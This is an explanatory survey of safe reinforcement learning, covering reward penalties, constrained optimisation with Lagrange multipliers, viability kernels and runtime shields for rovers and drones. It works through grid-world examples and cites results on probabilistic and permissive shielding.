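# Shielding and hierarchical methods for safe reinforcement learning, and how counterfactual harm constraints could be built into them

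## Why is a penalty for unsafe actions not enough?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by letting it try actions and giving it a number that rates the outcome, so that it gradually shifts towards the actions that earn more. Safe reinforcement learning deals with programs that must also avoid certain situations, such as collisions, while they learn, afterwards, or both. Shielding and hierarchical control are two of its methods. A more recent addition is counterfactual harm, an idea from work on causal reasoning that counts damage against a program only if a cautious fallback would have avoided it. All three respond to weaknesses in the simpler method of subtracting points for unsafe behaviour.

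### The Markov decision process

Suppose a rover carries parcels from a depot to customers. It can use the main road or an icy shortcut where there is sometimes an obstacle. The program that drives the rover is the agent. At each time step, the agent observes the state (position, speed, the distance to anything ahead, a reading of how slippery the road is), chooses an action (accelerate, brake, turn the wheels), and receives a reward, such as a positive number on delivery and a small deduction for every second of travel. The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state. The learner is the policy under training.

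The usual formal frame for this is the Markov decision process. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, list its parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function $r$, a function that gives the probability of each next state, a distribution of starting states, and a discount factor $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, which makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action, and not on how the rover got there. (One can also write the next state as a fixed function of state, action and a noise variable, a form that counterfactual reasoning needs.) Training then looks for the policy $\pi$ that achieves

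$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over all the ways a trip can turn out.

This objective contains no term for safety, so a crash matters only to the extent that it reduces the reward. Another problem is that the learner finds out what hard braking does on ice by trying it. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated environments for comparing safe learning methods, starts from the premise that a self-driving car should learn to avoid accidents without first having them.

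### Three families of methods

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) sorts safe reinforcement learning methods into three families. The first shapes the reward so that unsafe actions score badly. The second leaves the reward alone and adds a separate cost function, with a limit on the cost the policy may accumulate. The third blocks unsafe actions at runtime. The first two change the training objective, but the rover still carries out whatever action its policy produces. Blocking adds a check on the policy's actions before they reach the motors.

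### What a penalty buys

Suppose the shortcut is worth 2 extra units of reward per trip, because the parcel arrives sooner, and that the rover crashes there with probability 0.01, while the main road is free of risk. The designer subtracts a penalty $P$ for each crash. Choosing the shortcut then changes the average reward of a trip by

$$2 - 0.01\,P,$$

which is positive whenever $P$ is below 200. With a penalty of 150 the rover comes out half a unit ahead per trip, takes the shortcut every time, and crashes about once in a hundred trips. More training will not help, since this is the best policy for the objective as written.

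Koenighofer and colleagues showed the same thing on a small scale with a simulated delivery drone. They trained it to fly among buildings in wind that had a 5% chance of pushing it off course, and gave it a negative reward for collisions. Without a shield, the drone learned to take the shortest and narrowest path, with a relatively high risk of hitting a building, and it accumulated collisions as it learned. A larger penalty might have changed the path, so the demonstration shows only that a penalty can be too small to prevent unsafe behavior.

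A very large penalty can work in principle. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) proves, under certain assumptions, that every optimal policy is safe once the penalty exceeds some threshold. But the threshold can be extremely large for a short-sighted agent, because discounting shrinks a penalty that arrives late. If the rover collects its 2 units now, the crash comes 20 steps later, and $\gamma$ is 0.9, the penalty is discounted to $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%, of its face value, and the threshold in the example rises from 200 to about 1,645. A penalty can also be too large, because no real road is free of risk. If the main road carried a crash probability of one in ten thousand and a delivery were worth 10 units, any penalty above 100,000 would keep the rover parked at the depot.

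Whether a penalty is enough also depends on the training algorithm. Many popular algorithms add a bonus for randomness, known as entropy regularisation, so the finished policy gives every action at least a little probability, including fatal ones. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) shows that with this bonus, no finite penalty reproduces the safe solution exactly. However, a large enough finite penalty makes the most probable action in each state match the safe solution, so a designer could deploy only those actions. The proof covers environments where each action has a single certain outcome, so it doesn't apply to driving on an icy road, where the same action can have different outcomes.

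The designer does not know the 0.01 either, and has to find a workable penalty by trial and error. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position* that this is more than an inconvenience, because a penalty sets the rate at which performance is traded for safety, not the level of safety. In an example from outside reinforcement learning, searching for the penalty that would make half of a neural network's parameters zero took seven full training runs. They also point out that lowering a penalty relaxes the requirement but looks like routine tuning. For the rover, lowering the penalty from 250 to 150 raises the crash rate from zero to one trip in a hundred, but in the code the penalty is just one number among many.

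### Constraining the expected cost

The alternative is to write the requirement down separately. A constraint function $g$ assigns each state a number that is zero or negative when the state is safe and positive when it is not. For the rover, $g$ can be the negative of the gap in metres between its bumper and the obstacle: $-3$ with three metres to spare, above zero once the bumper has gone into it. Entering a state with a positive $g$ is a violation. Let the cost $c(s)$ be 1 in such a state and 0 otherwise, and let a crash end the trip, so that the average cost of a trip equals the probability of a crash. The constrained problem is then

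$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} c(s_t)\Big] \le d,$$

with $d$ the highest crash rate that the designer will accept. Vaskov, Schwarting and Baker (2024), in *Do No Harm*, use a variant that limits the largest discounted value of $g$ along a trip instead of a sum of costs, but it too takes an average over trips.

Most methods solve such a problem through its Lagrangian form, which folds the constraint back into the objective with an adjustable weight $w$, the Lagrange multiplier:

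$$\min_{w\ge 0}\;\max_\pi\;\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] - w\Big(\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c(s_t)\Big]-d\Big).$$

Training alternates between improving the policy for the current weight $w$ and updating $w$. To update it, the algorithm measures the crash rate, subtracts the limit, multiplies the difference by a step size and adds the result to $w$, never letting $w$ fall below zero. The weight therefore rises when the crash rate is above the limit and falls when it is below. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the weight as a learned penalty for violations. This is an improvement because the designer states an acceptable crash rate instead of guessing at a penalty.

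A limit on the crash rate still permits crashes. If the limit is 0.01 crashes per trip, the rover that takes the icy shortcut every day and crashes once in a hundred trips satisfies it. With exact measurements, a penalty weight that starts at zero would stay there, since the crash rate never exceeds the limit, and the learner would receive no penalty for crashing. A limit on the total or the average suits some quantities, such as the energy use of an electric car, which must stay within its battery charge (an example from Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez). A collision is different, because ninety-nine safe trips don't protect whoever is in the lane on the hundredth. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) make the same objection to cost limits in general in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, noting that an agent can violate the requirement at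 particular steps and still keep its total below the threshold.

Under a tighter limit of 0.005 crashes per trip, the rover's best policy is to take the shortcut at random on half its trips. No fixed penalty singles out this policy. With a penalty below 200 the rover always takes the shortcut, above 200 it never does, and at exactly 200 every mixture of the two scores the same. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) works through a similar two-state example, where the best policy has to randomise and the optimal penalty weight alone does not identify it.

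Suppose the algorithm updates the weight every 1,000 trips with a step size of 1,000. As long as the rover uses the shortcut, its crash rate exceeds the limit by 0.005, so the weight rises by 5 per update. The weight reaches 200 after 40 updates, by which time the rover has crashed about 400 times. After that, the weight hovers around 200 while the rover switches between always using the shortcut and never using it. The crash rate meets the limit when averaged over a long time. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) prove a general result of this form in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, provided that the weight keeps changing while the agent is in use. A designer who stops updating the weight and deploys the current policy gets either a rover that crashes at twice the permitted rate or one that never uses the shortcut.

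With neural networks the swings are less regular but no less real. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, traced violations during training to a weight that lags behind the policy and then overshoots. They added terms that respond to the size of the current excess and to its rate of change, and reported better results on the Safety Gym tasks. The benefit has not been uniform. *Saute RL* (2022), which proposes a rival method, found no significant difference between this version and an ordinary Lagrangian one, even after considerable tuning. Its figures for one simulated driving task, recorded during training, also show how little an average reveals:

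| Method | Mean safety cost | 99% quantile |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 19.88 | 68.02 |
| Ordinary Lagrangian weight | 16.65 | 64.07 |
| Weight with the added terms of Stooke and colleagues | 13.72 | 83.00 |

The added terms lowered the mean, but the worst 1% of results were worse than with no constraint. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) aims for steadier updates by using another controller from engineering to reduce the oscillation. The method has been tested only in simulation so far.

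A designer who wants no crashes can set $d$ to zero. Costs are never negative, so a policy can meet this limit only if practically all of its costs are zero. But an icy road may allow no policy with a crash rate of exactly zero, and then, as Vaskov and colleagues note, the penalty weight rises without end and destabilises learning. Even where a perfectly safe policy exists, the guarantee applies only once learning has finished. Crashes can still happen during training, because the weight is adjusted only in response to crashes that have already happened.

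Zhang and colleagues require $g(s)\le 0$ at every state and use a neural network to give each state its own penalty weight. They argue that a single weight makes a policy too cautious where the road is clear and still unsafe where it is not. They prove, under standard assumptions, that their procedure converges to a policy that is both safe and optimal, and in their simulations it outperformed earlier methods on safety and reward. This is probably as close as a penalty comes to making each step safe, but a learner can still take a fatal action while its weights are wrong.

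### States that are already lost

Checking $g$ one state at a time would not be enough, because a state can count as safe when a violation is already unavoidable. The viability kernel is the set of states from which violation can still be avoided. Whether a rover is inside it depends on its speed, its distance from obstacles and how slippery the surface is. In the simulations of Vaskov and colleagues, a rover drives on surfaces with friction coefficients between 0.3 and 1.0. At 5 metres per second, full braking takes about 1.3 metres on the best of these surfaces and 4.2 metres on the worst. If an obstacle is 3 metres ahead and there is no room to steer round it, $g$ is still $-3$, but on the worst surface the crash is already certain. The penalty will arrive several steps after the last action that could have prevented the crash.

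Definitions of the kernel differ when chance is involved. Vaskov and colleagues include a state if, for every way the uncertainty could turn out, some sequence of actions avoids violation. Massiani and colleagues include it only if a single policy avoids violation with certainty. Suppose an obstacle may roll left or right, and the rover must swerve before it can tell which. Vaskov and colleagues would include this state because a correct swerve exists in either case, but Massiani and colleagues would exclude it because no single swerve is correct in both. A controller that must act before it knows the outcome needs the stricter definition.

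When the rover is near the boundary or past it, it can fall back on a default policy, which Vaskov and colleagues assume the designer can supply. This is a fixed, cautious rule that avoids violations if possible and otherwise limits the damage. Full braking is the standard example. On the worst surface, with 3 metres to go, the braking rover still hits the obstacle, but at about 2.7 metres per second instead of 5, with less than a third of the energy. A default policy need not be the best response, since swerving sometimes saves a rover that braking would not. The states from which the default stays safe may therefore form only part of the viability kernel.

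A shield looks ahead in this way before each action. It blocks or replaces any action that would take the rover out of the viability kernel, whatever the reward, both during and after training. A hierarchy divides control between two levels. A high-level policy picks the route or hands over to a braking controller, while a low-level policy operates the wheels and brakes. The designer can enforce safety at either level.

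## How does a shield that promises absolute safety work?

The designer of a shield has to compute the viability kernel before the agent takes its first step. The original method treats the environment as an opponent that always does the worst it can. An agent that can stay safe against such an opponent can stay safe under any conditions the model covers, however unlikely.

### From circuits to learning agents

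Shielding comes from hardware verification. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) proposed attaching a small extra component, the shield, to circuit designs that are too complex to prove correct or that come from an outside supplier without source code. The shield reads the design's inputs and outputs and corrects any output that would break one of a few critical rules. One example is a traffic-light controller for a crossing between a highway and a farm road. The two roads must never both have a green light, both lights must be red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and green may not pass from one road to the other without both lights being red in between. A real controller may also contain timers, sensors and code for optimising traffic, but the shield needs only the three rules. The paper's tool built this shield in a fraction of a second.

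Bloem and colleagues required correctness, which means the combined system always obeys the rules, and minimum interference, which means the shield changes an output only when it must. A shield that kept both lights red forever would be correct but useless. They also assumed that violations are rare. After a violation, the shield could depart from the design's outputs for a fixed number of steps. If the design made a second mistake in that time, the shield still enforced the rules but no longer kept its changes to a minimum.

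That assumption suits a mature circuit better than a learner at the start of training. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, adapted the method to reinforcement learning and presented it at the AAAI conference in 2018. (Koenighofer and colleagues give the credit for the first such shields to a 2017 journal article by an overlapping group.)

Koenighofer and colleagues note that a shield fits the description of a high-level controller in supervisory control theory, which dates from the 1980s. Such a controller disables some of the actions of the controllers below it. Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, independently developed a similar scheme called justified speculative control. They use a theorem prover to establish which actions are safe in a model with continuous motion, and let the learner choose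 among those actions.

### The rule and the model

The designer first writes the safety rule in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of steps. In this notation, $G$ means "at every step from now on" and $X$ means "at the next step". Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a hot-water tank that holds up to 100 litres. The tank must never run dry or overflow, and to limit wear, its inlet valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. With one step per second, most of the rule reads

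$$G(\text{level}>0)\;\wedge\;G(\text{level}<100)\;\wedge\;G\big((\text{open}\wedge X\,\text{closed})\rightarrow (XX\,\text{closed}\wedge XXX\,\text{closed})\big),$$

and a matching clause covers the switch from closed to open.

The rule has to be a safety property, meaning that every violation shows up after a finite number of steps and cannot be undone. "The tank never overflows" is a safety property, but "the drone eventually reaches its destination" is not, because a late drone can still arrive. A shield cannot make the drone set off, but it can help indirectly, for instance by stopping the drone from draining its battery on the way.

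A standard algorithm turns the formula into an automaton, a simple machine that reads the steps one at a time and stores just enough information to detect a violation. For the valve, it stores how long ago the setting last changed. The automaton enters an error state when a step breaks the rule.

The designer also supplies a coarse model of the environment, called an abstraction. It lists what can happen after each action but gives no probabilities. In the tank's model, between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second when the valve is open, and between 0 and 1 litre flows out. The model doesn't include the heater's energy use, which the learner has to find out. It must include every event that happens in reality, but it may also include events that never do.

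### The safety game

Combining the automaton with the model gives a finite graph for a two-player game. The agent chooses an action, and the environment then chooses any response the model allows. The agent loses if the automaton ever reaches its error state.

To solve the game, an algorithm works backward from the states where the agent has already lost. Call this set $L_0$. Each round adds the states from which the environment can force the agent into the set, whatever the agent does:

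$$L_{i+1}=L_i\,\cup\,\{\,s : \text{for every action } a,\ \text{some response leads from } s \text{ into } L_i\,\}.$$

The algorithm stops when a round adds no states, which must happen eventually because there are finitely many. Koenighofer and colleagues note that the computing time grows in proportion to the size of the graph. The states left over form the winning region $W$. $W$ is the viability kernel in its stricter sense, where the agent must act before it knows how the uncertainty will turn out.

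In each state of $W$, the shield permits the actions for which every possible response leads to a state in $W$. At least one such action exists, since otherwise the algorithm would have added the state to the losing set. An agent that starts in $W$ and takes only permitted actions therefore stays in $W$ forever.

The tank's game has 602 states, but its solution is easy to check. Opening the valve commits the agent to three seconds of inflow, which can raise the level by up to 6 litres if nothing flows out. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. After the valve closes, the tank can lose up to 3 litres before the valve may open again, so the shield does not let the valve close until the tank holds at least 4 litres.

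### A small grid with wind

Suppose a drone flies over a grid with rows A, B and C from south to north and columns 1 to 5 from west to east. A building fills column 5. At each step the drone can hover or move one cell north, south or east. If it starts the step in row A or B, the wind may push it one extra cell east. Row C is sheltered, and it is the only row where the drone can fly west. The drone cannot leave the grid, and the rule is that it must never hit the building.

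The losing set starts with column 5. In the first round, the algorithm adds 4A and 4B, because a gust can carry the drone into the building after any action it takes there. The sheltered cell 4C is safe because the drone can hover there.

The second round adds 3A to the losing set because every action from there has an outcome in that set. Moving north leads to 3B or, with a gust, to 4B. Hovering leads to 3A or 4A, and moving east leads to 4A or the building. Cell 3B stays out of the losing set because moving north from it leads to 3C or 4C, which are both safe.

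In the third round, every remaining cell has at least one safe action, so the algorithm stops. The table lists the actions the shield permits.

| Row | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C (sheltered) | south, east, hover | south, east, west, hover | south, east, west, hover | west, hover |
| B | north, south, east, hover | north, hover | north | lost in round 1 |
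| A | north, hover | north | lost in round 2 | lost in round 1 |

At 2A, the shield blocks hovering even though the building is three columns away. One gust would push the drone into 3A, a second into column 4 and a third into the building. Three gusts in a row may be very unlikely, but the model includes only what the wind can do, not how often it does it. Shields with a risk threshold are less strict.

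### Pre-shields and post-shields

A pre-shield gives the learner a list of permitted actions before it chooses one. At 2B, the drone's learner would choose between moving north and hovering. The learning algorithm must be able to accept such a list. According to Koenighofer and colleagues, several common algorithms, including proximal policy optimization and deep Q-learning, have versions that can.

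A post-shield lets the learner choose freely and then checks the choice. If the learner at 2B chooses east, the shield replaces this with a permitted action and sends that to the motors. Alshiekh and colleagues also let the learner submit a ranked list, from which the shield takes the first safe action. It picks one itself only if every action on the list is unsafe. A post-shield is easier to attach, because it works even with a finished policy that was trained without it. However, the policy may continue to propose unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay in place after training. (The choice between the two designs also affects how well the agent learns.)

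Both designs use the same winning region and give the same guarantee. From the first step of training, the agent never breaks the rule, whatever learning algorithm it uses, provided that:

- the rule as written covers everything the designer wants to prevent, and is a safety property;
- the model includes every response the real environment can produce;
- the shield receives correct readings of the quantities that the rule and the model mention;
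- the agent starts in the winning region;
- the shield checks every action before it takes effect, and its software is free of errors.

If the starting state lies outside the winning region, no such shield exists for the task. The designer then has to weaken the rule or justify a less pessimistic model.

Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield is as permissive as possible for its model, blocking only the actions it must. For every blocked action, they construct an environment that fits the model and everything observed so far, in which the action leads to a violation with positive probability, whatever the learner does afterwards. A shield that guarantees safety in every environment the model allows must therefore block that action. A coarser model would make the shield block more actions.

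### Experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues tested their shields in simulation on two grid worlds and three other tasks. In the grid worlds, a robot had to visit coloured regions in a set order.

| Task | Rule | Time to build the shield | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot in a 9×9 grid | Do not crash, and do not stay on a bomb for more than two steps in a row | 2 seconds | Only unshielded robots received negative rewards |
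| Robot in a 15×9 grid with a moving opponent | Do not crash into the walls or the opponent | 0.6 seconds | Only unshielded robots received negative rewards |
| Car driving around a block | Do not hit a wall | 2 seconds | The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training, and the shielded car never crashed |
| The Atari submarine game Seaquest | Surface before the oxygen runs out, but not early without any rescued divers | Not reported | The shielded agent broke neither rule and scored about as well as the unshielded one |
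| Hot-water tank | The rule given above | Under 1 second | Agents with and without shields found the best policy, the shielded ones much sooner |

The lack of violations adds little evidence, because the proof already rules them out under the conditions tested. The models of both grid worlds were exact, and in Seaquest the shield read the depth, the oxygen level and the number of divers directly from the simulator, while the learner saw only the screen. The experiments are better evidence that a shield for a small task takes seconds to build and that an agent can still learn its task with one in place.

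In their 2025 review for *Communications of the ACM*, Koenighofer and colleagues demonstrated a shield for a learner controlling a delivery drone in a grid with buildings and a second drone. They built the shield assuming that the second drone was trying to cause a collision, so the guarantee held for anything that drone might do within the model. The learner received a reward for reaching its target, a negative reward for a collision and a small negative reward for every step. They trained it with and without a pre-shield for 100,000 steps and averaged the results over five runs.

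The unshielded drone eventually learned to avoid collisions and earned a similar reward, but it collided many times while learning. The shielded drone had no collisions and learned the task in a fraction of the time. According to the paper, this was because avoiding the other drone was the hard part of the task, and the shield handled it. A shield might speed up learning less in a task that is hard for other reasons.

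### Partial observation

The shields described so far rely on knowing the current state. Suppose the drone in the wind example has a poor position sensor that can only narrow its location to 1B or 2B. The shield can then permit only the actions that are safe in both cells, which are moving north and hovering.

If the drone cannot tell whether it is in 3B or 4C, no action is guaranteed to keep it safe, even though both cells belong to the winning region. It must go north in 3B but hover or fly west in 4C. The shield therefore has to solve the game over sets of possible cells. The nine winning cells in the example form 511 such sets, and each additional cell roughly doubles the number.

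Koenighofer and colleagues note that computing policies under partial observation is hard and in some cases undecidable, meaning no algorithm can solve every instance. A practical shield can allow only a smaller list of actions that it can prove safe, but it then also blocks some safe ones.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) tested shields in partially observed environments where rewards were rare. The shields kept the agents safe and could improve both learning speed and final performance. The agents also stayed safe after the researchers switched the shields off, which could be useful when a shield is too cautious. But without the shield, safety depends on what the agent has learned, and the proof of safety no longer applies.

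### Several agents

The game grows quickly as agents are added. Two drones on the 12 free cells of the example grid have 144 combinations of positions, and ten drones have about 62 billion. A centralised shield monitors all the agents and restricts their joint action, so it has to account for all these combinations. It also needs reliable communication with every agent.

In a decentralised design, each agent has its own shield. Suppose two drones hover on either side of an empty cell. Each can safely enter if the other stays out, but if both shields permit the move, the drones may collide. The designer needs a right-of-way rule that every shield follows without knowing what the other agents will choose. Researchers have built both centralised and decentralised shields, although Koenighofer and colleagues note that most verification problems are undecidable in a distributed setting. A designer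 can also treat the other agents as opponents, as in the two-drone demonstration. This requires no cooperation, but it blocks more actions than necessary when the others are also trying to avoid a collision.

### When the model is wrong

The main objection to shields is that their guarantee depends on the accuracy of the model. If gusts can carry the drone two cells but the model leaves this out, the drone can take the only action the shield permits at 3B, flying north, and still crash into the building. A more cautious model can rule out the task. If the model included two-cell gusts, the backward computation would add 3B and all of row A to the losing set, so no shield could exist for a drone based in row A.

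Koenighofer and colleagues accept that a shield will not keep the agent out of a state that the model wrongly treats as harmless, and that no shield can ensure that a camera system has classified an object correctly. Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for a model the main downside of their approach, but they argue that it is unavoidable because, when the safety of an action depends on the state, any method that prevents unsafe actions needs some information about which actions are unsafe in which states. They add that the model can be coarse, and that it was worth the effort in their experiments.

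This is a good answer to anyone who hopes to prevent the first crash without prior knowledge, but it does not help a designer find out whether a particular model is right. The construction also offers little protection against a wrong model. If the environment does something that the model rules out, the game moves to what Alshiekh and colleagues call a paradise state, which counts as won for the agent whatever happens next, so the shield permits every action from then on. This is consistent with the proof, which covers only environments that fit the model, but it removes the protection just when the model has failed.

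Fulton and Platzer assume that physical models are never complete. Their method compares each observed step with the model's equations. While the two agree, the agent chooses only among actions that the proof covers. When they disagree, it may try any action, and the size of the disagreement can serve as a reward signal that leads it back to conditions the model describes. In preliminary experiments with a simple cruise-control model, this reduced the number of unsafe states outside the modelled conditions. But the method detects a disagreement only after the step has happened, so it can't prevent a crash if the first unexpected gust carries the drone into the building.

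A more cautious design would switch to a default policy, such as braking or landing, as soon as the agent leaves the winning region or the model fails. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025), which builds on the work of Fulton and Platzer, notes that a suitable kind of safety proof automatically yields an explicit fallback policy. The proof shows that this policy is safe only within the model, so the fallback is a sensible precaution without a guarantee when the model fails.

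### Explaining a shield's decisions

Even with a correct model, an operator may want to know why a shield blocked an action. A shield is usually a large table that lists the permitted actions in each state but not the reasons for them. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) replaces the table with a series of small decision trees, which are flowcharts of simple questions such as whether an obstacle is less than 5 metres away.

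The first tree sorts states into four categories. A state is safe if every action is acceptable, critical if only some are, dangerous if none is but no violation has happened yet, and unsafe if the rule is already broken. In the wind example, 1B is safe, 2A is critical, 3A is dangerous and the building is unsafe. A second tree shows which actions the shield permits in the current situation. If the operator asks about a blocked action, a third tree shows how that action could lead to a violation even if the agent took the safest available action at every later step. In one of the paper's examples, a vehicle is at position 3 and an obstacle is at position 7. Keeping the same speed would bring the vehicle to position 5, and from there it would hit the obstacle within two steps even if it braked.

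The reductions in size were largest for complicated shields. For a simulated three-lane highway where the car could change its speed, the full table had 232,216 entries and a single decision tree for the whole shield had 555 nodes. The tree for the four categories had 57 nodes, and the trees for permitted actions had about 45 on average. In the simplest highway task, the category tree and the single tree had 7 nodes each. The method works best when the user supplies helpful measurements, such as the distance to the nearest hazard. Rieder and colleagues used tree size to measure how understandable an explanation is, and they leave a study with users for future work.

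## Can a shield guarantee a low risk instead of no risk?

An absolute shield needs at least one action that cannot lead to a violation, and many real machines have no such action. Suppose the drone's motors can cut out at any step, however rarely, and the drone then falls. Every action in every cell could then end in a crash, so the first round of the two-player game puts the whole grid in the losing set and no shield exists. Leaving motor failures out of the model would make a shield possible again, but its guarantee would not cover a real danger. For sensors and motors that fail infrequently, Koenighofer and colleagues recommend giving each failure a probability and requiring the probability of a violation to stay low.

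### Risk within a fixed number of steps

A probabilistic shield permits an action if the agent, after taking it, could still keep the probability of reaching a bad state within $h$ steps at or below a threshold $\varepsilon$. The horizon $h$ matters because even a small risk per step makes failure nearly certain over enough steps. A motor that fails on average once in 10,000 steps has a 0.2% chance of failing within 20 steps, but will almost certainly fail within 100,000. Koenighofer and colleagues suggest setting the horizon to the length of the mission, the expected battery life or the time that a safety procedure takes.

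Let $x_h(s)$ be the smallest achievable probability of reaching a bad state within $h$ steps from state $s$. It equals 1 if $s$ is already bad. Otherwise $x_0(s)=0$, and for longer horizons

$$x_h(s)=\min_a \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\,x_{h-1}(s'),$$

where $P(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$. The sum for a particular action is the risk of that action, and the shield compares it with $\varepsilon$.

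In the small grid with the building in column 5, suppose a gust comes with probability 0.05 at each step that starts in row A or B. The sheltered row C has zero risk. From 4B, the best action is to fly north, which ends in the building if there is a gust and in 4C otherwise, so the risk is 0.05. From 4A, the drone needs two steps to reach shelter, so the risk is $0.05+0.95\times0.05=0.0975$. From 3A, flying north leads to 4B if there is a gust and to the safe cell 3B otherwise, so the risk is $0.05\times0.05=0.0025$. With a horizon of 20 steps and a threshold of 3%, the permitted actions change as follows.

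| Cell | Smallest risk | Absolute shield permits | Probabilistic shield permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2A | 0 | north | north, east, hover |
| 3A | 0.25% | nothing | north, hover |
| 3B | 0 | north | north, south, hover |
| 4B | 5% | nothing | nothing |
| 4A | 9.75% | nothing | nothing |

The absolute shield blocked hovering at 2A because three gusts could come in a row. The probability of that is one in 8,000, so the probabilistic shield permits hovering there. If a gust carries the drone to 4B, no action meets the threshold, and the shield has to switch to a default policy or allow only the safest action available.

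Koenighofer and colleagues tested this kind of shield on their delivery task with a 5% chance of displacement by wind, where the unshielded drone had chosen the narrowest path. They compared thresholds of 0, 0.03 and 0.05 over a horizon of 20 steps, with wind direction varying from cell to cell. With a threshold of 0, the drone flew all the way round the building and ended with a lower reward. The other two shields let it fly between the buildings, but a little further from the walls than the unshielded drone. Lower thresholds led to fewer collisions in training. The drones with thresholds of 0.03 and 0.05 also learned faster and earned more reward than either the unshielded drone or the one with a threshold of 0.

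### Small risks add up

The shield applies the threshold to each decision, assuming that the agent will be as careful as possible afterwards, but nothing forces the agent to be careful. Koenighofer and colleagues illustrate the problem with an agent that chooses between a cautious action A and a risky action B at each of several steps. The probability of reaching a bad state within four steps must not exceed 0.1, and a policy meets this requirement only if it takes B at most once.

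Suppose each use of B in the example has a 6% chance of ending badly and A has none. The shield permits B at the first step, since the agent could choose A from then on and keep its total risk at 6%. If the agent survives each step, the shield permits B at the second, third and fourth steps for the same reason. An agent that takes B every time has a 22% chance of ending badly, more than double the limit, even though the shield permitted every action. Similarly, a threshold of 5% per decision can allow a total risk of 64% over 20 steps.

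The shield could instead remember that the agent has already used B and block it from using B again. Koenighofer and colleagues rejected this because such methods tend to be conservative and hard to compute, and because they restrict an agent for past risks that did no damage. Blocking B altogether works in this example, but elsewhere the same rule can leave an agent with no permitted action even though safe policies exist.

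Whether a shield should count past risks depends on what the designer has promised. If a drone is still in the air, a gust that never came doesn't affect the danger ahead. But a promise that at most one flight in ten will crash applies to all flights, including those that took the same risk and crashed. A shield can't guarantee that limit if it stops counting each risk once the drone has survived it.

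The delta-shield, which Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues introduced in 2020, has the same weakness. For a parameter $\delta$ between 0 and 1, it permits an action if $\delta$ times the action's risk is no greater than the risk of the safest action in the same state. With $\delta=0.5$, an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest one.

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which this fails. An agent makes a three-step trip, and the last step carries an unavoidable 10% risk. At each of the first two steps, the agent can proceed safely or accept an extra 10% risk. If the limit for the whole trip is 20%, one extra risk is acceptable because it brings the total to 19%, but two bring it to 27.1%. A delta-shield with $\delta=0.5$ permits the risky option at both steps, because each time the option raises the risk of the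 remaining trip from 10% to 19%, which is less than double. The delta-shield can also be too strict. When the safest action has no risk, double that risk is also zero, so the shield blocks every risky action, just as an absolute shield would.

### Why no shield can be both safe and fully permissive

Heck and colleagues asked whether a better design could avoid these problems. They set a limit $\nu$ on the probability of ever reaching a bad state and defined two properties that a designer would want:

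- Strong safety: whatever policy the agent uses, the policy that results from the shield's corrections reaches a bad state with probability at most $\nu$.
- Strong permissiveness: if a policy already meets the limit by itself, the shield never changes any of its choices.

An absolute shield has both properties when $\nu$ is zero. Heck and colleagues proved that for every limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is an environment in which no shield has both.

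The proof uses a rover that is diverted at random to junction 1 or junction 2, with equal probability. At either junction, turning left is safe and turning right causes a crash. The limit on the probability of a crash is 0.5. A policy that turns right only at junction 1 crashes half the time, which meets the limit, so a strongly permissive shield must allow that turn. A policy that turns right only at junction 2 also meets the limit, so the shield must allow that turn too. But a policy that turns right at both junctions will then always crash, because whichever junction the rover reaches, the shield receives the same history and the same choice as under one of the two acceptable policies and must allow the turn. Adding a random step before the diversion extends the argument to other limits.

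The shield in this proof can use the full history of the trip, so more memory does not help. It still lacks the rover's plan for the junction the rover did not reach, which matters because the limit applies to all the ways a trip can turn out and the shield observes only one.

### Optimistic, pessimistic and saturated shields

A shield therefore has to make an assumption about how safe the policy would have been on the paths not taken. Heck and colleagues define an optimistic shield, which assumes the policy would have been as safe as possible, and a pessimistic shield, which assumes it would have been as dangerous as possible.

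The optimistic shield keeps a running total of the extra risk that the policy has accepted. Let $V_{\min}(s)$ be the smallest achievable probability of ever reaching a bad state from $s$, and let $Q_{\min}(s,d)$ be the same probability after the choice $d$, which may be a random mixture of actions. If $p_k$ is the probability of getting as far as step $k$ along the observed path, the total after step $t$ is

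$$\sum_{k=0}^{t} p_k\,\big(Q_{\min}(s_k,d_k)-V_{\min}(s_k)\big).$$

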